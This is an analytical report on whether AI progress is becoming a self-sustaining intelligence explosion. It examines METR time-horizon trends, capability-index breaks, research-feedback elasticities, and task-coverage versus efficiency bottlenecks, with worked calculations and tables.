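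METR has to keep changing its tasks because models outgrow them. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours on the revised set were unreliable. The November update changed the tasks again, so its results can't simply be added to the earlier series. When METR fitted different curves to the original data, an exponential fitted much better than a curve with a singularity. That comparison covered data only up to March 2025, so it missed most of the faster period.

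A one-time gain from a new training method can also look like an explosion. If horizons normally double every seven months and a new method makes them a further eight times as long over 18 months, the doubling time falls to about 3.2 months for that period and then returns to seven. Reinforcement learning may have had this effect. Developers used little computing power for it at first, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing power until it made up a large share of the total. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and for this reason predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The exponential growth reported in November doesn't rule out such a slowdown, since a trend fitted over a long period would hide a change in its last few months.

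Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the horizons. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks whose length METR had only estimated. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate. However, METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. Their fast times would make long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower than it is.

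Even a true singularity in this series might mean little. Ord compares the horizon to the average time before a machine fails, which goes to infinity when reliability reaches 100%. A system with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kind of tasks METR uses, however long, but it could still be poor at other work. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

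*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. That finding covers only four months, however, and the comparison relies on converting ECI scores into horizons.

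### Breaks in the trend of capability indices

A trend-break test checks whether two straight lines that meet at some date fit a series better than a single line, by more than chance would explain. It suits an index like the ECI, on which analysts usually treat a constant number of points a year as steady progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch found no acceleration on a fourth measure, the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a break.

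In a later estimate for a single company, METR found that Anthropic's progress on AECI, the company's internal version of the ECI, was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR's range for the overall speed-up in capabilities is roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

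A break of this kind yields two growth rates, one before and one after, and any of the three curves can fit both. The test will also find a break in a series that bends upwards smoothly, because two lines fit a bend better than one. To tell a single step from continuing acceleration, analysts would need to see whether the growth rate keeps rising after the break.

The two best-known readings of the Anthropic result disagree on how strongly it points to an explosion rather than fast but steady progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but treats what happens after that as a separate question and raises his estimate of the chance of an explosion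 only moderately. He notes that some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, as with reinforcement learning, rather than from a larger research effort. Davidson's reading seems safer, because the index shows that the slope has changed but not that it will keep changing.

### Estimating how improvement responds to the level

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose a test that uses the whole series. They estimate an elasticity, p, over a moving window of recent data. This is the percentage change in the rate of improvement when capability rises by 1%, and it corresponds to r in the continuous equation. If p stays above 1, they infer that a singularity is possible and calculate the latest date for it. If p is 1 or less, and outside inputs don't push the rate up without limit, they rule a singularity out.

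If a capability score rises from 100 to 200 while its monthly gain rises from 10 points to 30, the level has doubled and the rate has tripled, so p is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or 1.58. If p stayed at that value, the score would reach infinity about 17 months after it stood at 100. A small error in p can change that time a great deal. With a p of 1.1 it would be 100 months, and with a p of 1 the score would never reach infinity.

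The choice of scale can reverse the conclusion. If the scale's zero point were 50 points higher, the same scores would be 50 and 150. The level would then have tripled along with the rate, p would be exactly 1, and the data would show ordinary exponential growth. Such choices therefore affect the estimate, although Jafari and colleagues state that they do not. Their scale sets capability to zero at a reference date, where its logarithm is undefined. The problem is serious for any index with an arbitrary zero.

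The time horizon has a natural zero, so the test is easier to apply to it. Comparing the seven-month trend at GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes with the 131-day trend at 320 minutes, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, gives a p of about 1.09 and a singularity between five and six years later. Using the 89-day trend for models since 2024 instead of the 131-day trend gives a p of about 1.18 and a singularity after only about two years. Both calculations are crude because they mix sets of tasks, and together they show that the present data can't settle much.

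A proper version of the test would need much better records. Jafari and colleagues ask for benchmarks with fixed prompts, random seeds and test questions, and for a second, separate family of benchmarks that produces the same result within the margin of error. They also want to track computing power, energy and data over time, because a laboratory that doubles its chips will improve faster even if its AI contributes nothing. But fixed benchmarks are hard to keep, because the same questions have to work over a wide range of capability, and METR has already had to replace or extend its tasks twice in under two years.

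Even perfect data on p would not include the generation time. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report how long their rounds currently take, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. These figures could show whether rounds are getting shorter and whether they are approaching a minimum length, which capability scores cannot show.

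## Measuring how strongly AI progress feeds back into itself

Capability can rise faster for reasons other than AI doing research, such as a bigger budget for chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore try to measure the feedback itself, which is how much an improvement in one model improves its successor. Their threshold is 15% more research productivity for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They derive it from an equation with three factors, and rough data exist for each.

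### From the Jones equation to a feedback loop

In Jones's model, L researchers improve algorithmic efficiency, A, at a pace proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β). With the number of researchers fixed, a 1% gain in efficiency therefore raises the pace of improvement by about (1−β)%. This direct effect could sustain an acceleration on its own only if 1−β were above 1, and studies of software and AI algorithms have found lower values.

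People do all the research in that model. Cunningham and colleagues add AI as a two-step loop. Better algorithms and computing power for training produce a more capable AI system, which then helps find better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities of the two steps.

Suppose that 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%, and 1% more capability raises the pace of improvement by 0.3%. Then 1% more efficiency raises the pace by 0.6% through capability. If the direct effect in Jones's model adds 0.2%, the total is 0.8%, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 15% longer than the one before. If 1% more capability raised the pace by 0.5% instead, the total would be 1.2%, and each doubling would take about 13% less time than the one before.

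The calculation holds the number of people and chips fixed. A company that buys chips fast enough can speed up its progress even if the total is below 1, but that acceleration would end when the purchases stopped growing. The basic version also leaves out revenue from better AI, which can pay for more chips.

To bring in data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI agents and the computing power for experiments into one quantity, research effort. They assume that all effort builds on existing algorithms in the same way, whether it comes from people or machines, so that the historical record of human research can help to predict what AI research will do. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration then becomes:

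return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

This is the same condition as before in a different form. If m and s are the two responses, the loop adds λ × m × s to the direct effect of 1−β, so the total exceeds 1 when λ × m × s exceeds β. Dividing both sides by β gives (λ ÷ β) × m × s > 1, where λ ÷ β is the return to research.

### The return to research

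The exponents λ and β are hard to estimate separately, but their ratio is easier to estimate. In Jones's model, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to R^λ ÷ A^β, where R is research effort and A is efficiency. More effort raises the growth rate, while past discoveries lower it by making new ones harder to find. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, these two effects must cancel, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The return to research, λ/β, is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

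The shortcut fails when progress isn't steady. Suppose the true return is 1, and effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year. A laboratory then starts increasing its effort tenfold a year. At first efficiency still only triples, so the ratio falls to ln 3 ÷ ln 10, or 0.48, although the return is still 1. In general, the ratio understates the return while progress is accelerating and overstates it while progress is slowing.

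Progress has been somewhat unsteady lately. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Inputs have also surged. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid this unsteadiness by using a 2024 estimate of efficiency growth, which predates the surge.

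Researchers estimate efficiency growth by comparing models' capabilities with the computing power used to train them. Epoch AI's *Capabilities index* describes a statistical version of this method, which splits the gains of leading models into a part due to more computing power and a part due to better software. Efficiency is thus estimated as a residual, like total factor productivity, so any error in the computing figures also affects the efficiency estimate.

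Research effort grows at the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of the laboratory's spending. This is because a laboratory that minimizes its costs will spend until an extra dollar adds the same amount of progress whichever input it buys, which makes each input's share of spending equal to its elasticity. If laboratories misjudge which inputs are useful, the shares reflect their beliefs rather than the true elasticities.

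A hypothetical laboratory spends 30% of its research budget on people, 60% on experiments and 10% on running AI agents. In one year it doubles its staff, triples its experiments and runs ten times as many agents. The average of ln 2, ln 3 and ln 10, weighted by budget share, is 1.10, so research effort roughly triples. If agents took 30% of the budget and experiments 40%, effort would grow 3.8-fold instead. If efficiency tripled in both cases, the estimated return would be 1 with the original shares and 0.82 with the new ones, but nobody outside the laboratories knows the actual shares.

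Cunningham and colleagues settle on a return of 1. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year. They base the effort figure on staff numbers at leading laboratories, which have grown two- to threefold a year, and on the world's stock of AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year. They leave out the growth in AI agents, on the grounds that agents probably still account for little of the spending.

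### Where the 15% threshold comes from

To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency improves a model as much as doubling its training compute. Across models in Epoch AI's data, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 4.5 points for each doubling and 15 for each tenfold increase.

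They define capability as e raised to the ECI score, so each extra point multiplies it by the same factor. Adding 50 points to every model's score would multiply all the capability figures by a constant and leave the elasticities unchanged, so the scale's arbitrary zero, which causes trouble for other tests, doesn't affect this one. Changing the size of a point makes no difference either, because the response of effort per point and the number of points per unit of compute would change in opposite directions.

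The main weakness is the assumption that efficiency and computing power are interchangeable. Some algorithms help large models much more than small ones, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips might gain little from them. Cunningham and colleagues still consider this the best measured part of the condition. They also note that efficiency could accelerate without capability accelerating if each gain in efficiency added fewer and fewer points to the ECI. So far the ECI has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, which suggests that this is not happening.

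With a return of 1 and a slope of 6.5, the product exceeds 1 if research effort rises by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, per ECI point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so under this calibration, acceleration would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

### How far the estimate falls short

The response of research effort to capability is the hardest factor to measure, and Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for it. They compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 0.09 per point. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a feedback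 strength of 0.56, below the threshold of 1. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required an almost twelvefold uplift.

The true figure may well be lower than 0.09. The engineers probably overestimated their uplift, and uplift on engineering tasks exaggerates the gain in research effort, because research needs experiments as well as labour. If a doubling is closer to the truth than a quadrupling, the response is only 0.04 per point. Also, the fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model.

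But an average can hide a recent rise. Suppose uplift rose from nothing to 1.5-fold over the first ten points, then to fourfold over the last six. The average response would still be 0.09, but over the last six points it would be 0.16, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Testing whether acceleration is currently sustaining itself requires the latest value, which the survey can't provide.

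They also propose an indirect estimate that avoids surveys, in which the AI workforce equals the number of copies multiplied by their quality. Earlier estimates imply that one ECI point is equivalent to running 16% to 35% more copies. How much this adds to total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. Reaching the threshold of 0.15 per point would take about half the budget at the upper estimate and all of it at the lower one. Laboratories are therefore unlikely to have crossed it while agents were still a small expense, though the estimates date from 2023 and combine two studies of different tasks.

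Spending on agents has since grown quickly. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily AI bill rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to around $600 in late August. At that rate, the bill would be about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. Calculating the agents' share of the budget would also require the cost of salaries and experiments.

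Running more copies of a model may be a poor substitute for having a better one. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from one run on one task. If the pattern is general, though, laboratories can't get a self-sustaining acceleration just by running more of the AI they already have.

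### Tenfold efficiency growth reverses the verdict

The finding that the condition is not met depends heavily on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which is one of several competing estimates. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The figures in the following table come from putting other rates of efficiency growth into Cunningham and colleagues' formula, and are not their own. Research effort still triples every year, and the response is still 0.087 per point (0.09 when rounded).

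| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point | Feedback strength | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.36 | No |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.56 | No |
| 7-fold | 1.77 | 0.09 | 1.00 | Break-even |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 0.07 | 1.18 | Yes |
| 50-fold | 3.56 | 0.04 | 2.01 | Yes |

At tenfold growth, the threshold falls to about 0.07, which is low enough for the survey that failed the test earlier to pass. The break-even point is sevenfold growth, which is well inside Ho's interval.

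This doesn't show that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun. The tenfold estimate covers more recent progress, and research effort has probably grown faster in that period too. If effort grew by more than about 3.7-fold a year, the condition would fail again even with tenfold efficiency growth. Ho also suspects that much of the measured gain came from using a few algorithms at ever larger scale, which would not continue with a fixed supply of chips. This led Ho to think an explosion less likely, despite the higher estimate of efficiency growth.

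In a note on the work, METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, another of the nine co-authors, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They write that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The test is better for showing which numbers matter than for determining whether such an acceleration will happen.

Even if the condition were clearly met, it might not stay met. Suppose training a model involves two necessary steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's use to a tenth reduces the total from 100 units to 55, an efficiency gain of about 80%. Cutting it to a tenth again reduces the total to 50.5, a gain of only 9%. The other step now uses nearly all the computing power, and the feedback fades unless AI learns to improve that step too. Cunningham and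 colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think it very likely that AI will be better at some parts of the work than others. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, research can at most double that speed.

### A test that assumes full automation

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson proposed a simpler test in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI has taken over every task in AI research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. The AI workforce then grows in proportion to software efficiency, so the two responses in Cunningham and colleagues' condition multiply to 1. The test is then whether the return to research exceeds its break-even value of 1.

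The two tests can therefore give different results without contradicting each other. Cunningham and colleagues' figures put the two responses at 0.56 during a period when people still did much of the work. Full automation would raise this to 1 or more, and the outcome would then depend on a return that they estimate to be right at the break-even point.

Eth and Davidson define the return, r, as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In their example, the first doubling takes a month. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. That may be close to how much leading AI systems were improving each year when they wrote, including gains from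 hardware growth. So progress could be fast for a while even if it fails the test.

They collect estimates of r from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimizing under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (solving logical puzzles) | 3.5 |
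| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They consider the vision estimate more relevant to leading AI than those for the other specific fields, though it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure, 4, is very rough. It comes from dividing the median class of algorithms' 28% yearly improvement on large problems by the growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, which was about 7% a year.

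Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these studies miss. Better prompting, tools and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Counting new abilities, and not just old ones achieved with less computing power, might double it again. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. But all past progress happened while computing power was growing, and with a fixed supply of chips researchers could run fewer and smaller experiments. So they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, and conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if AI automates its own research and people do not intervene.

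That conclusion depends on the upward adjustments, which are informal guesses. Without them, halving the vision estimate of 1.4, as Eth and Davidson halved their overall range, would give 0.7. The vision data also concern the cost of training a system, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of using one.

They also consider training time, which limits how short a round of improvement can be. They argue that a laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. With a 30-fold gain, it could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for improving the model. They expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it. For the rounds to keep shrinking, though, every other step, such as testing the model, would also have to get faster.

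### Flawed data and the case for experiments

Later in 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that such estimates rest on flawed data and a flawed model. Analysts had measured research effort by counting published papers in a field. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came to language models from computer vision. Counting only the staff and chips of a few companies misses academic research. If effort grew more slowly outside the companies than inside them, the true return would be higher than measured.

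The data on results are no better. For most fields analysts have only a single average rate of improvement, so they have to assume that progress was constant. Ho and Whitfill's estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models all had central values above 1, but their ranges were wide and extended below 1. They then calculated what would happen if the number of AI researchers grew but the computing power for experiments did not. On a standard assumption about how the two combine, all the estimates fell by a factor of about three, to below 1.

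They would object to the model even with perfect data. Jones designed it for economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply the research workforce by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so with enough of them it predicts almost instant progress. In practice, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time to run. Like Ord, they add that the model covers only growth in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence.

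Ho and Whitfill concluded that researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further statistical analysis of old data. A laboratory could randomly assign computing budgets to groups of researchers and measure how much each group discovers. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small models work in large ones, or measure how much apparent software progress comes from better training data. Tests at the scale of the leading models would be expensive because each needs enough chips to train such a model.

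Whitfill later worked on Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which meets part of the criticism. Its method requires estimating only how much research effort changes when capability rises slightly, not how AI and people combine at every level. But Cunningham and colleagues still infer the return to research from average growth rates and treat human and AI effort as interchangeable once they enter the total. They also suggest cheaper versions of the experiments. A laboratory could vary the amount of AI labour in each team instead of the number of people. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

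### What laboratories could publish

Much of what the test needs already exists in company records. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that would help most:

| Figure | What it would help to measure | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including post-training | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | A few uncertain estimates |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | Growth of research effort | Total staff numbers |
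| Spending on experiments, by area and year | Growth of research effort | Estimates for a few companies |
| Spending on running AI for research, by area and year | Growth of research effort, and its response to capability | No published share of the budget |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | A check on the growth of research effort | Partial estimates, with no series over time |
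| Efficiency gains at several sizes of model | Response of capability to efficiency | Estimates that mostly assume size makes no difference |
| Controlled trials of what a better model adds, and results on real training problems | Response of research effort to capability | Surveys and benchmarks |

The price index matters because computing gets cheaper every year while salaries do not, so the same budget buys a different amount of research each year. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the share of technical advances that AI produces.

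Companies have started to release some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents and how the company allocates computing power. The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 also help, but they only measure progress in pretraining.

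Commercial secrecy limits this kind of measurement. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was able to publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. More openness might not settle the question, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations the same kind of access as its own risk assessment teams, which would let them estimate the feedback without publishing the underlying figures.

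## Whether task coverage or efficiency holds the feedback back

In Jones's model, all research effort adds up to a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible and instead divides AI research into tasks that limit one another. AI then has to cover more of the tasks and do more work per unit of computing power, and the slower of these two improvements determines whether progress keeps speeding up.

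### Two conditions, both necessary

The model has a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips for running AI. People can do every task, but AI can do only some. Coverage (Tadepalli's word is "capability") is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power used to run it, not counting training. Efficiency also includes quality, because the model treats an AI that does a task better like one that does it with less computing power.

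When AI technology, A, improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. As in Jones's model, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so scarce tasks hold back the total. Acceleration eventually becomes self-sustaining if and only if both of these hold:

- Efficiency: λη > β
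- Coverage: λμ > (1 − σ)β

Under the first condition, efficiency gains must expand the AI workforce faster than ideas get harder to find, after allowing for duplicated work. Under the second, the set of tasks left to people must shrink fast enough to keep raising the limit those tasks place on research. The second condition is easier to meet when σ is high, because plentiful work on some tasks then makes up better for a shortage on others.

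Dividing each left side by its right side gives two returns, both of which must exceed 1. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, η is 1.2, μ is 0.3 and σ is 0.61. The efficiency return is 1.2, which is above 1, but the coverage return is only 0.15 ÷ 0.195, or 0.77. Progress would eventually slow, even if η were ten times larger.

### The ceiling that uncovered tasks impose

Even with unlimited AI labour, research output could be at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what people produce alone, where α is the share of tasks AI covers. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which makes the exponent about −2.56. The limit is then 5.9 times the human-only output if AI covers half the tasks, and about 370 times if it covers 90%.

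If tasks could not replace each other at all (σ = 0), these ceilings would be 2 and 10, because people freed from half or 90% of the tasks could put two or ten times as much work into the rest. The ceilings are higher than that because abundant AI work on the covered tasks partly makes up for scarce human work on the others.

Research output is lower when the supply of AI labour is limited. The figures below, from Tadepalli's formula, give output as a multiple of what the human researchers produce alone.

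| Coverage | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

At 50% task coverage, raising AI labour from 10 to 1,000 times human labour adds little. But when AI labour is only 10 times human labour, raising coverage from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the same chips run the same number of AI workers, who have to cover more tasks.

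Coverage never reaches 100% in this model, so it is unsuited to studying full automation, as Tadepalli acknowledges. Eth and Davidson assumed full automation and tested what would follow. Tadepalli's conditions depend on how fast coverage grows, which researchers can try to measure now.

The conditions describe the long run, so a large temporary speed-up is possible even if they are not met. If AI could never learn 5% of research tasks, acceleration would have to end, but the ceiling on research output would still be about 2,200 times the human-only level.

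### From time horizons to a return of 3.45

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. The ratio of these rates in natural logarithms, 0.92 to 0.86, gives a calibrated efficiency return of 1.07 (95% interval: 0.45 to 2.52), barely above the threshold. If efficiency were the limit, each doubling of cumulative research would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5%.

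Coverage is harder to measure because there is no public list of the AI research tasks that AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only totals. Tadepalli therefore infers the growth of coverage from METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time.

To infer coverage from a model's time horizon, Tadepalli ranks research tasks by how long a skilled person needs for them and assumes that the model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Coverage is then the share of researchers' working hours spent on the shorter tasks, which depends on how work is distributed across task lengths. Tadepalli assumes a Pareto tail, so beyond four hours, the share of work in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). With Tadepalli's estimate of 1.31 for k, each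 doubling of the horizon beyond four hours covers about 60% of the work that was still left to people.

METR's horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power for training, which an explosion with fixed chips could not draw on. The coverage return is then:

k × software share × horizon growth ÷ ((1 − σ) × staff growth)

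With the logarithm of the horizon growing by 1.93 a year, this comes to 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Software alone would shrink the uncovered share of work by more than two-thirds a year, several times faster than the condition requires.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each drawing all six inputs at random from plausible ranges. Coverage and efficiency were both sufficient in 49% of them, only coverage in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%. The median coverage return was 2.01, well below the 3.45 from the central inputs, because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below their central values than above them. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

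Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Learning its growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth met both conditions, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

### How much depends on the lengths of tasks

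The estimate of k is based on little data. METR has human completion times for 96 suitable tasks, and only 15 of them take longer than four hours. The estimate also changes depending on where the fit starts, whereas it should stay about the same if the tail has a Pareto shape. Tadepalli reports estimates for several starting points and for a separate set of real programming jobs from open-source projects. The returns in the following table come from putting those estimates into the coverage return formula.

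| Tasks used for the fit | Number of tasks | k | Coverage return if σ is 0.61 | Coverage return if σ is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, over 1 hour | 27 | 0.52 | 1.4 | 0.53 |
| METR, over 2 hours | 19 | 0.73 | 1.9 | 0.75 |
| METR, over 4 hours | 15 | 1.31 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Open-source jobs, over 4 hours | 21 | 1.87 | 4.9 | 1.9 |

If the horizon doubles every 131 days, every estimate of k passes with the central value of σ, but the two lowest fail if tasks can't replace each other at all. The lowest also fails with the central σ if the horizon doubles every 196 days, its average pace since 2019.

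The estimate of 1.31 may be too high, because leaving out long tasks makes the tail look thinner than it is. METR's data contain no human time above 18.5 hours. Of the 31 tasks that METR thinks take eight hours or more, only five have measured times, and Tadepalli leaves out the rest. The estimate of 1.87 is biased in the same direction, because the developers who supplied the open-source jobs had to choose jobs of at most two hours or split up longer ones.

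The fitted tail also implies that long tasks make up an oddly small share of the work. In METR's data, tasks over four hours account for 74% of the working hours, but if the tail continues with a k of 1.31, tasks longer than a 40-hour week account for less than 4%. With a k of 0.52 above four hours, they would account for 22%. The low figure might be right if researchers can break every long project into short, separate tasks. But keeping a project on course for months may itself be a task, and METR's tasks, which have clear goals and automatic scoring, would not include it.

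So the coverage return could easily be half of Tadepalli's central estimate or less. It has more room to fall than the efficiency return. This supports the view that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, but less strongly than the gap between 3.45 and 1.07 suggests.

### Rival estimates of efficiency growth

Analysts' estimates of the rate of efficiency growth differ by more than a factor of ten, largely because they measure different things. For years, the standard estimate was that efficiency roughly tripled annually. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated this rate in 2024 from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, finding that the computing power needed to pretrain a model to a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months).

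That estimate covers a period that ends before reinforcement learning became a large part of training, and it misses gains like those Ivanov found at constant perplexity. Later estimates try to include all of training. Cunningham and colleagues list two, 3.5-fold a year (Whitfill and colleagues, 2025) and tenfold a year (Ho, 2026). The first has a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold.

None of these figures measures the compute needed to run a model, which determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run on its chips. The closest estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who in 2025 tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA with open models. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that it fell by a factor of 3.2 a year (90% interval: 1.5 to 6.8).

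*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Total cost is the right measure for a customer, but several of the reasons it falls would not help a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. Hardware gets cheaper, sellers cut their margins, and developers spend more on training to make models cheaper to run, for example by training a small model to imitate a large one. Tadepalli cites an older estimate that cutting running costs tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much computing power for training.

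The following table shows how much the choice matters. The efficiency return in each row is the growth rate divided by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth.

| Measure | Gain per year | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, only changes that help equally at every scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Training of image classifiers to a fixed accuracy | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Pretraining of language models to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
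| Price of running open models at a fixed score, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| All of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.46 |
| All of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.68 |
| Total cost of a fixed benchmark score | 13-fold | 2.98 |

Tadepalli's 0.92 is a weighted average of the first four rows, with half the weight on the price of running open models. Dropping the first row and sharing its weight between the two other training estimates would raise the return from 1.07 to about 1.24. The result is therefore close to the threshold in large part because of the first row, which is an outlier.

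### Gains that grow with scale

The outlier comes from another 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, but nearly all of it came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. Changes that helped equally at every scale gave only a 2.6-fold gain over the period. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work for gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models.

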